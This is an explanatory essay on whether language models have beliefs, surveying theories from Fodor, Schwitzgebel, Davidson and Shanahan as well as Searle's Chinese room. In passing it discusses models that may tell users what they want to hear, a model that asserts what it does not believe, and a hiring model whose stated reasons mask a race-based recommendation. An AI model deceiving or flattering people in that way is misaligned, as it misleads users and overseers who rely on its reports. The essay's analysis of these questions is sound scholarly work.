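# Do language models have beliefs, and what would count as evidence that they do?

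## What a language model is and what counts as a belief

A large language model is a computer system that has learned, from an enormous amount of text, to predict how a text continues. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. They answer factual questions in fluent sentences and usually get the easy ones right, so people say that Claude thinks the meeting is on Tuesday or that ChatGPT believes the museum is free, much as they would of a person. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the positions in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. These range from the view that crediting a model with beliefs is a category error, through the milder view that it is a useful pretence, to the view that a system which answers questions must have beliefs behind its answers.

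When someone asks a chat model "Is Paris the capital of France?", it answers "yes". When someone asks it in a fresh conversation "Is it false that Paris is the capital of France?", it answers "no". If a person gave these two answers, we would have little doubt about what they believed. We have much more doubt when a model gives them, and the reason has to do with how it produces the word "yes".

### From the question to the word "yes"

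A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The network works on numbers, so software first has to convert text into them. It splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and pieces of words. "Is Paris the capital of France?" is about seven tokens, including the question mark. Each token then gets an embedding, a long list of numbers. At this stage, the list for "capital" is the same whether the text is about cities, money or uppercase letters.

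The lists then pass through the layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps at each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, with more weight on the tokens that matter more. The list for "capital" can therefore take in information from "Paris", and the list for the question mark can take in information from the whole question. Then a small network reworks each list separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

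At the last layer only the list at the final token counts. The model uses it to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so whatever the network has picked up about Paris and France has to reach this one spot if it is to affect the answer. In symbols, the output is

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.9, with the rest spread over other openings such as "Correct" and "Paris". The software picks a token, usually one with a high probability, adds it to the end of the text and runs the process again. A long answer is this step many times over.

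The weights come from training. Developers give the network the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that follows, and adjust the weights slightly so that this token gets a higher probability next time. After trillions of words they have a base model, which continues text well but is not much use for anything else. Given only the Paris question, a base model might continue with a second quiz question, because quizzes usually list one question after another.

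Getting a base model to answer questions depends partly on how the input is laid out. If the text looks like a transcript in which an assistant has been giving good answers, the most likely continuation is another good answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions an early version of this technique that put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Further training turns the base model into a chat model. Developers train the network on example dialogues, then have it produce several answers to the same question, ask people to rate them, and adjust the weights to favour the higher-rated answers. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. The most advanced models are also trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which they produce token by token like any other text.

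### Does prediction rule out belief?

One response is that the question is already settled, because a system that predicts tokens has no beliefs. Shanahan (2022) made a careful version of this argument in *Talking About Large Language Models*. For Shanahan, giving a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" amounts to asking which words tend to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "the Shire" is when the text is about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. Only people distinguish the fact about the real world from the fact about a novel; the network does the same thing both times. Shanahan considers it a category mistake to confuse knowing which word follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing a fact about twinkling.

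Millière and Buckner call the general form of this inference the redescription fallacy. It is the inference that because developers trained a network to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. People who reason this way overlook the later training, which has other aims, and mistake the goal that shaped a system for a full description of how the system works. Herrmann and Levinstein make the point with evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but it still produced animals that track the truth about some things, because doing so helps them reproduce. A network trained to predict text about countries might likewise predict better by registering which capital belongs to which country.

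The reply shows only that training on prediction leaves open whether a model has beliefs. Shanahan was writing about the simple question-answering systems of 2022, and he allowed that something built around a language model could in principle warrant talk of belief. Both sides can agree that the training method does not settle the question and that someone has to examine the trained models.

### Propositions, beliefs and credences

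In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. This sense is broader than the everyday one, which often suggests religion or a degree of doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that, in the philosopher's sense, people also believe that they have heads.

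What someone believes is a proposition, which is what a sentence says. A proposition can be true or false, and different sentences can express the same one. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, as do "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris". Belief is one of several attitudes a person can take to a proposition, alongside hope, doubt and fear. It differs from the others because the person takes the proposition to be true. There is disagreement about what else belief requires. On some theories it requires a representation inside the head, and on others it requires patterns of behaviour.

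Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and bets are the usual way to give the number a meaning. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the standard account, she should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. But belief may not be the same thing as high credence. A person with a ticket in a huge fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the question as open until the draw.

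The 0.9 that the model gave to "Yes" is the probability of a word, though it looks like a credence. It would drop if the model began more of its answers with "Correct", even if nothing changed in how the model treats France. Millière and Buckner report an argument by the philosophers Keeling and Street, who call getting from a word's probability to a credence a "bridging problem" and think it intractable.

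### Saying, knowing and being conscious

To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. In the question "Is it false that Paris is the capital of France?", the words "Paris is the capital of France" have their normal meaning, but nobody is asserting them. The answer "no" does assert something. The German logician Gottlob Frege insisted on this difference between a content and the act of putting it forward, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that asserting something commits the speaker to its truth. Whether a model can commit itself to anything is about as doubtful as whether it can believe anything. For a model, then, "assertion" has to mean something weaker, namely output that presents a proposition as true.

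People often assert things they don't believe. They may be lying, acting in a play, or reading someone else's words aloud. People also never state most of their beliefs, and they deliberately hide some, as a Muscovite in 1937 might have hidden the belief that Stalin's purges were wrong. Saying "yes" is therefore good evidence of belief only when there is reason to rule out lying, acting and reading aloud. That is easy in ordinary conversation between people, but all three are plausible for a system that learned to speak by continuing texts that people wrote.

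Knowledge requires more than belief. Someone can firmly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia but can't know it, because it is false. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Most have amended that definition since Edmund Gettier criticized it in 1963, but they still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. Engineers who say that a model "knows" a fact often mean something weaker. Shanahan grants that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but nobody thinks an encyclopedia believes its articles.

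Whether a model is conscious is a separate question from whether it has beliefs, and only belief is at issue here. A man who thinks plaid ties are hideous still thinks so when he is asleep, and people are conscious of only a few of their beliefs at any moment. So someone can hold a belief without consciously thinking about it. Perhaps only beings with some consciousness can have beliefs at all, but that claim needs its own argument. A model could turn out to believe that Paris is the capital of France without anyone having shown that it has conscious experience.

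### Four ways to get "yes" and then "no"

Training may have stored a fact in the model's weights that correctly links Paris to France, and the model may have used it for both answers about Paris. That would be knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia contains knowledge, except that the model also retrieves the entry and fits it to the question.

A model could also answer correctly by learning a pattern of wording. Sentences that call Paris the capital of France must be very common in the training text, and a network could learn to answer "no" when "Is it false that" is followed by a very familiar sentence. It would then be right about Paris without registering which sentences are true, but wrong about popular falsehoods and true sentences that people seldom write. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a giant table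 of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are like that, since models produce text that is not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. They take more seriously the weaker suspicion that a model may do well close to familiar examples and fail when the wording changes, in which case its success is little evidence of competence.

Or the model may be imitating a speaker. To continue a story well, a network has to keep track of what each character wants and believes. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that the assistant in a chat is another such character, or persona. On their account, a base model learns to produce many personas, and later training selects and refines one. This explains some odd outputs. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which it could do without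 believing it has a body. In a case closer to the Paris example, a model that developers had trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues read this as a shift towards a nineteenth-century persona, for whom 38 would be the right answer. If they are right, a model's "yes" shows what the character would say.

Other experiments also support this account. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that after further training on third-person stories about human characters, the assistant showed the characters' traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions in a model's activations that push its output towards a trait. Directions extracted early in the base model's training still worked on the finished chat model, which suggests that later training adjusts existing personas rather than creating them. However,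 these results are about character traits, which are quite different from beliefs about facts such as geography. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

The remaining explanation is that the model believes Paris is the capital of France, meaning that something in the system takes this to be true and both answers follow from it. If this explanation is right, a model planning a trip for someone with an appointment at the French foreign ministry should also send her to Paris, even if nobody mentions capitals.

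These explanations overlap. On some theories, a stored fact that the model uses in the right way might be a belief, and a model imitating a speaker still needs a source for the speaker's facts. The pattern of wording is the real alternative to belief, because on that account nothing in the model corresponds to the proposition. All four explanations predict "yes" followed by "no", so those answers don't show which explanation is right.

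### Mistakes and lies

What counts as a belief matters outside philosophy because much else depends on it, including whether a language model can lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition, on which to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the man is with his cousins. The comrade has in fact moved to the cemetery, and the interrogators find him there. The prisoner's statement is true, but he has still lied under this definition because he believed it was false.

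Suppose a chat model tells a user that the capital of France is Lyon. If the model believes this, it is mistaken. If it believes the capital is Paris, it is lying only if it also intends to deceive. If it has no belief either way, it is neither mistaken nor lying. Checking the answer against an atlas measures its accuracy but cannot tell these cases apart. Honesty depends on whether statements match the speaker's beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, relies on this distinction between honesty and accuracy. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, observe that people already use beliefs and desires to define and evaluate harmful behaviour in models, although it is uncertain whether those concepts apply to models.

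Herrmann and Levinstein give the practical example of a company that has a model interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire, with reasons. The reasons may sound plausible but have nothing to do with what produced the recommendation, which might have been the candidate's race. Someone who could find out what the model took to be true about the candidates could check for this.

The fix also depends on why the model says "Lyon". If it has the fact wrong, a developer can train it on the right one. If it has the fact right and says "Lyon" anyway, more training on geography will not help.

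## What different theories of belief require, and whether language models meet them

Suppose a chat model outputs that the capital of France is Lyon, while something inside it still represents Paris as the capital. Whether the model believes it is Paris depends on what a belief is. Some philosophers think a belief is an internal state. Others think it is a pattern in how the believer tends to act and react, and others think it is whatever an interpreter has to assume to make sense of the believer's behaviour. With people the choice of theory rarely matters, because someone who has the internal state usually shows the pattern as well, but a language model might have one without the other.

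### Belief as an inner state

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the role of belief. Its best-known defender was the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. On his account, a woman who believes the bakery shuts at six has a state in her head that means the bakery shuts at six. If she wants bread, this state helps cause her to go out at half past five. If she notices that it is already seven, the same state leads her to conclude that the bakery has shut.

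Fodor insisted that beliefs and desires are real causes. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes his remark that if his wanting is not literally responsible for his reaching, "it's the end of the world". He also thought that thoughts have parts. If the thoughts that the dog chased the cat and that the cat chased the dog consist of the same inner symbols in a different order, it is easy to explain why anyone who can think the first can think the second.

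A representationalist therefore wants to look inside the model. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Their main example is a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". It learned to produce mostly legal moves without being given the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

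So the activations carry information about the board, which is one of the conditions. But the network might not use that information, since a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board itself. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different piece on a square, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This meets a further condition, that a representation must affect what the system does. Memory of past games doesn't explain the result either, because the researchers had excluded from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the network did just as well on those games.

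The remaining conditions are that representations combine in recognisable reasoning, that their structure mirrors that of what they represent, and that something like natural selection produced them. For reasoning, Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that models build an internal picture of the world. For example, the activations of Meta's Llama-2 arrange cities and landmarks in a pattern resembling a map. For structure, they cite an experiment with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After seeing only examples that matched reds to their numerical colour codes, it could also match blues to theirs, which suggests that it had already registered how the colours relate to one another. For selection, they point to training, which keeps the weights that reduce error.

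Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence against representation in language models. The Othello network seems to rely partly on thousands of narrow rules. In another study, models that could handle a fact in the form "A is B" failed when it took the form "B is A", which is some evidence against their having the reusable symbols Fodor described. The conditions for representation also come in degrees, and a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them to a small extent. Goldstein and Levinstein still think the case for representation in language models is strong. Their argument assumes that a computer's states can mean something, which John Searle denied in his Chinese room argument, and that a network can refer to things when its only information about them comes from text.

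Even if they are right, representing a proposition is not enough for believing it, because a model has to represent the proposition that Lyon is the capital of France in order to deny it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a believer might also need to mark propositions internally as true or false and use those marks in deciding what to say. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed conditions for recognising such a belief-like representation, but they consider the present evidence inconclusive. Researchers can keep looking because they can inspect every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

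### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as if it were true. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a version with three kinds of disposition: to behave, to draw conclusions and to have certain experiences. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go to the fridge when she wants a beer and say "yes" if asked whether there is any. If she learns that Jennifer is in the kitchen, she will infer that there is beer near Jennifer. If she opens the fridge and finds no beer, she will feel surprised.

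On this view, having the right pattern of dispositions is enough for belief, whatever kind of brain or machinery produces it. Schwitzgebel compares belief to personality. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in acting and feeling like one. The dispositions also have exceptions that nobody could list in advance. A woman who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but she might wear them to repel an unwanted suitor, which is consistent with her belief.

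The main argument for the view is that it matches what people care about when they ask what someone believes. Schwitzgebel imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who both avoid plaid dungarees, wince at them and think less of people who wear them, but whose minds work very differently inside. He argues that if "belief" applied only to Trina, we would need a new word for what she and Jordan share, and we would use it far more often than "belief". Some philosophers, including Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, reply that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel answers that studying human mechanisms gives a science of human belief, and that a general account should leave room for aliens and computers.

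Language models cause trouble for this theory because of the experiences. If a system has no conscious experience at all, it lacks a large part of the pattern, and Schwitzgebel counts it as at best an in-between case, partly a believer and partly not. He also expects the dispute over machine consciousness to go on for a long time. His way round this is a new concept, belief*, pronounced like the old one, which leaves experience out. He first set out its conditions in a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023). A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

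- it consistently says so when someone asks directly;
- it often says so, or something that fits, when the fact bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the fact or claims not to know it;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from the fact and its other beliefs* when they matter to its answer, and comes to believe* those as well.

In 2023 Schwitzgebel thought that models generally failed these conditions. When he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table (cobalt), it said iron and then switched to technetium without explanation. But it rejected his suggestion that the capital of France is Nice, and it recommended places for a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital. So perhaps GPT-4 believed* that Paris is the capital and had no belief* about which element is two places to the right of manganese.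 He expected models to become steadier. In the later article he says that if behaviour alone counts, language models may soon believe things and perhaps already do.

Belief* usefully allows different answers for different propositions, since the same model can believe* one and lack any belief* about another. But it does not distinguish a believer from a perfect imitation of one. Schwitzgebel accepts that on a purely behavioural theory even a block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it always acted exactly like a person who had them.

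### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its behaviour. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett developed the main versions, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). On this view, beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. A man who walks to the bus stop at ten to nine probably believes that a bus is due, provided he wants to catch it. If he is trying to avoid a colleague who takes the nine o'clock bus, he probably believes that bus comes later. No single action reveals a belief, so an interpreter has to find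 a combination of beliefs and desires that fits a great deal of behaviour.

When a believer uses language, an interpreter also has to work out what its sentences mean. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unfamiliar language and can tell only which sentences she accepts as true, and in what circumstances. Whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes. Suppose she accepts one sentence whenever it rains. The natural translation is "It's raining", but that assumes she can tell when it is raining. If, for all the interpreter knows, she is just as likely to be wrong about the weather as right, the sentence could equally mean "It's dry".

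Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which says that an interpreter must assume the subject is largely right and largely coherent before assigning her any beliefs. Davidson thought this assumption was unavoidable. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he considers the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. If they had none of our other beliefs about the earth, such as that it is a large body circling the sun, it is doubtful that they had a belief about the earth at all. People can have a false belief about something only if they have enough other true beliefs to be thinking about it.

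Under the principle of charity, a chat model that occasionally contradicts itself may simply have some false beliefs, as everyone does. But if it affirmed both a claim and its negation on most topics, an interpreter could not sensibly credit it with thousands of contradictory beliefs. No set of beliefs would fit its answers better than any other, so the interpreter would have to give up attributing beliefs to it.

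In Lewis's version of charity, from "Radical Interpretation" (1974), the interpreter should assign the beliefs that the subject ought to have, given the evidence the subject has had. This seems a fairer way to interpret a language model, whose evidence is mostly text. If a popular falsehood is repeated throughout the training data, the interpreter could attribute that belief to the model without treating the error as a breakdown.

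Dennett's version is more permissive. He held that a system is a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, which he called taking the intentional stance. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this might count simple chatbots and chess computers as believers. Shanahan uses Dennett's idea to caution against taking talk of a model's beliefs literally. Saying that a phone thinks it is in the car park does no harm because nobody takes it seriously, but he warns that with language models people are likely to forget that they are speaking loosely.

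For interpretationists, what a system wants matters as much as any inner representation, and this is less clear for a chat model than for a chess computer, whose goal is fairly clear. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat dispositions to act as a separate question, and are much less confident about it. One doubt is whether producing text counts as acting. They reply that some models control robots, and that a person whose whole life took place in text would still have beliefs. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A version of ChatGPT that had played the responder tended to make higher offers when it later proposed.

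Better evidence comes from agents, models with access to tools such as web browsers and code editors. A coding agent can break a large task into parts, write a program, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes that the bug is in a certain file. But Goldstein and Levinstein list several complications. The user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and slight changes in the instructions can change what the agent pursues. The point about users seems weak, since employees also take goals from other people and still have beliefs.

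Goldstein and Levinstein consider this changeable behaviour potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If rewording a question produces quite different behaviour, the model may have no stable set of beliefs and desires. An interpretationist could reply that each conversation produces a separate agent, or that the model has a constant aim, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. Goldstein and Levinstein think both replies deserve more work and leave the question open.

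### Davidson's stricter demand

Davidson thought that belief requires more than interpretable behaviour. In "Thought and Talk" he argues that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief. He reasons that to believe something, one has to understand that one could be mistaken, which requires grasping the difference between true and false belief. He argues that only creatures who interpret one another's speech can grasp this difference. It follows that dogs and babies have no beliefs, which many philosophers regard as a good reason to reject the argument.

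Language models are an odd case for Davidson's demand that a believer have the concept of belief, because they easily talk about mistakes. They apologise for errors, and they can follow a story in which a character has a false belief. Psychologists test children with such stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a dispute over whether models that pass have any general grasp of other minds, since researchers found in 2023 that small changes to the story could make them fail. The test cannot settle much anyway, because a model with the concept of belief in Davidson's sense would need beliefs about Sally's beliefs, and anyone who doubts that it has beliefs about Paris will doubt that it has these.

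### The objection from sequence prediction

Shanahan argues independently of these theories that a model only predicts which words come next, and that belief requires some way of telling truth from falsehood. He compares Bob, who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple chatbot that says the same. Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or argue the point and change his mind, but the chatbot's underlying model has nothing outside itself to check its words against. For Shanahan, a system can have beliefs about the shared world only if it can update its beliefs in light of evidence from that world.

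This is why he treats a bare model and the system around it differently. In his view, it at least makes sense to say that a whole system has beliefs, though for a simple chatbot the claim is false. The word "belief" fits better as the system gains ways to check its claims. He thinks it would be less problematic for a system that forms hypotheses about a picture, verifies them and is then trained further not to repeat the false ones. He remains cautious even about robots, because they have not learned language by living among people who speak it.

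The systems Shanahan had in mind date from 2022. An agent that runs its code, reads the error message and revises its diagnosis is checking what it wrote against something other than text it has learned. It still doesn't share a world with other speakers the way a person does, but by Shanahan's standard, the case that whole systems have beliefs is stronger than it was.

A related objection draws on the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that someone who cannot change a belief in response to strong evidence does not really hold it. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it seems unable to change its beliefs in this way. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still adapt within a conversation when a user gives it new information. They conclude that, even if Helton is right, a model could have beliefs that last as long as the conversation. But then what it learned about Paris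 in training might not count as a belief, because it stays in the weights whatever the evidence.

As for the bare model, Shanahan says that its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words it predicts are true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this does not follow from the fact that the model predicts words. This is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor who cares only about profit. Decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, represents her as choosing the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

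EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s).

Here *s* ranges over the ways things might turn out, P(s) is her credence in each, and U(a, s) is how much she values the result of the action in that case. Her interest in profit appears only in U. Suppose a share will gain or lose her 100 dollars. If her credence that it will rise is 0.7, buying it has an expected gain of 40 dollars, and if her credence is 0.4, an expected loss of 20. She is just maximising profit, but we can't predict whether she will buy without also knowing her credence. She needs beliefs about companies because she wants to make money, and a network might need something like beliefs about countries because its training rewards good predictions.

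A language model might need beliefs, but this doesn't show that it has any. Levinstein and Herrmann mention evolutionary models in which creatures do better by misperceiving their situation, or by not learning about it at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

### Starting from what models do

*Going Whole Hog* (2025), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, starts from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of belief. Cappelen and Dever argue that answering a question requires knowledge and that knowledge requires belief, so ChatGPT has beliefs. They set consciousness aside. The argument depends mostly on the word "answers". A sceptic will say that a model produces sentences that serve as answers, much as an encyclopedia does, and that this doesn't show it believes anything.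 Cappelen and Dever take the everyday description literally and think the sceptic has to show why it is wrong.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend the weaker position that it is reasonable to treat something that appears to have a mind as having one until someone gives a reason not to. They recall the idea that if we had corresponded with a pen pal for a lifetime, we would not need to see him to conclude that he had a mind. They then examine two common kinds of reason for not treating such things as having minds.

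One argument against attributing beliefs to language models is that they fail in ways a real believer would not. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's, the tutor should suspect that she memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but warn that failures can have other causes. Models were known for being bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. People also make strange mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although Noah built the ark.

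How much a failure matters also depends on how demanding the theory of belief is. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. A model's lack of this discomfort rules out belief if the discomfort is part of believing, but is irrelevant if the discomfort is merely a fact about humans. An isolated mistake shows little, but on Schwitzgebel's conditions, repeated failures to use the same proposition show that a model does not believe* it.

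The other kind of reason concerns how models came about or how they work. Some critics say that beliefs are superfluous because matrix multiplication, the arithmetic inside the network, already explains the output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that explaining behavior by neurons does not usually rule out explaining it by beliefs, so the critics have to say why the two kinds of explanation compete in a machine. The arithmetic also explains every output equally well after the fact but predicts none of them, whereas saying that a model believes Paris is the capital of France at least predicts how it will plan a trip. Other critics argue that a model has the wrong history for understanding, because it never learned language by sharing thoughts with a listener. They would have to show that such a history is necessary, which is disputed.

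The paper grants that debunking sometimes works. When a model says that it feels joy, the many human descriptions of joy in its training data plausibly explain the words without any feeling. What a model says about Paris is harder to dismiss this way. Sentences in the training data can explain why the model repeats that Paris is the capital of France, but not why it correctly answers a new question that depends on that fact.

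They themselves propose crediting models with beliefs only in an undemanding sense. A model has an F-belief, named after Fodor, if it has an internal state with the right content that plays the causal role of belief. They allow that this may leave out much of what human belief involves, but they think an F-belief would still be a real mental state. A belief*, by contrast, depends only on behaviour. The model that says "Lyon" might have an F-belief that Paris is the capital if its representation of Paris still guides its other choices. Its answers to direct questions, however, count against its having the corresponding belief*.

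The theories therefore call for different experiments, and the same result can matter a great deal on one and very little on another.

| Theory | Decisive evidence for belief | What would count against belief |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism (Fodor) | An internal state that represents the proposition as true and guides answers and choices | No such state, or one that a probe can read but the model does not use |
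| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | A steady pattern of action, inference and conscious reaction across many situations | Behaviour that changes under slight pressure; without conscious experience, at best an in-between case |
| Belief* (Schwitzgebel) | The same steady pattern in the model's text alone | Frequent denials, claims of ignorance, or failure to draw obvious conclusions |
| Interpretationism (Davidson, Lewis, Dennett) | A set of beliefs and desires that predicts and makes sense of most of what the system does | Behaviour so incoherent that no such set fits better than another |
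| Davidson's stricter demand | A grasp of the difference between true and false belief, in addition to interpretable behaviour | No understanding that one can be mistaken |

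## Searle's Chinese room argument and the replies to it

The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program doesn't give a computer any meaning. If he was right, the Othello board that researchers found in a network's activations is only a pattern that people can interpret as a board, and no number of such patterns would amount to a belief.

The dispute is about intentionality, the property of being about something. (Despite the name, it has no special connection with intending.) The belief that the bakery shuts at six is about a bakery, but a general feeling of anxiety may not be about anything. Since every belief is about something, a system without intentionality has no beliefs.

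### The man in the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, responded to some researchers' claim that programs like the one Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale literally understood stories. Schank's program answered questions about short stories. In one story of the kind it handled, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people say he didn't. The program could give answers like this because its programmers had supplied it with a "script", a stock of information about what usually happens in restaurants.

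Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle tested strong AI by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. He follows these rules, which identify each symbol by its shape alone, to work out which symbols to pass back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", or that they call what he returns "answers" and the rule book "the program". In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

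The people outside also give Searle stories in English and questions about them, and his answers in both languages look equally good to them. But he understands the English stories and not the Chinese ones, even though he does everything with the Chinese that a computer would do. He concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

If someone passed in the Chinese for "Is Paris the capital of France?", Searle would send back the Chinese for "yes". He believes that Paris is the capital, but that belief plays no part in producing his answer, and he would have sent the same symbols if he had never heard of France.

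### From the room to a general argument

Searle later gave the argument in numbered steps, in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reproduces them. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have contents, which means they have semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
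4. So running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor is enough to produce one.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. A logic student can learn to write down "Q" whenever she has "P" and "if P then Q" without knowing what either letter stands for. The room is meant to support the third step, since the man has all the syntax but still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

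Several critics dispute the first step. They argue that a written program may be mere syntax, but a running computer is a physical machine in which some voltages cause others. David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody fails because it treats baking as if it were only the recipe, and Chalmers thinks Searle makes the same mistake about computers.

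Searle had partly anticipated this. He granted that every computer has physical powers, but pointed out that the same program could in principle run on very different materials, such as a system of water pipes, or a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. The only causal power these machines must share is the ability to get from each stage of the computation to the next. Searle thought that power obviously couldn't give the symbols a meaning. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, think a suitable pattern of causes could. The numbered argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because anyone who thinks such a pattern is enough will reject either the first step or the third.

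In the 1990s Searle argued that even syntax exists only relative to an observer. He claimed that with enough ingenuity we could interpret the molecules in a wall as running the word processor WordStar. Ned Block and others reply that a real computer would have done something different if its user had pressed another key, and that nothing comparable is true of the wall, however we interpret its molecules.

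### Original and derived intentionality

A road sign reading "Lyon 40 km" is about Lyon only because people use and interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A driver's belief that Lyon is 40 kilometres away has original intentionality, because it is about Lyon without anyone having to interpret it.

Searle held that computers have only the derived kind. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the machine prints "4", but the symbol means four only to the people who programmed the machine or use it. On this view, a chat model's "yes" is about Paris in the way the road sign is about Lyon. Searle also gave no weight to everyday remarks such as "the thermostat perceives changes in temperature." The computer scientist John McCarthy had written in 1979 that even machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people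 have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false.

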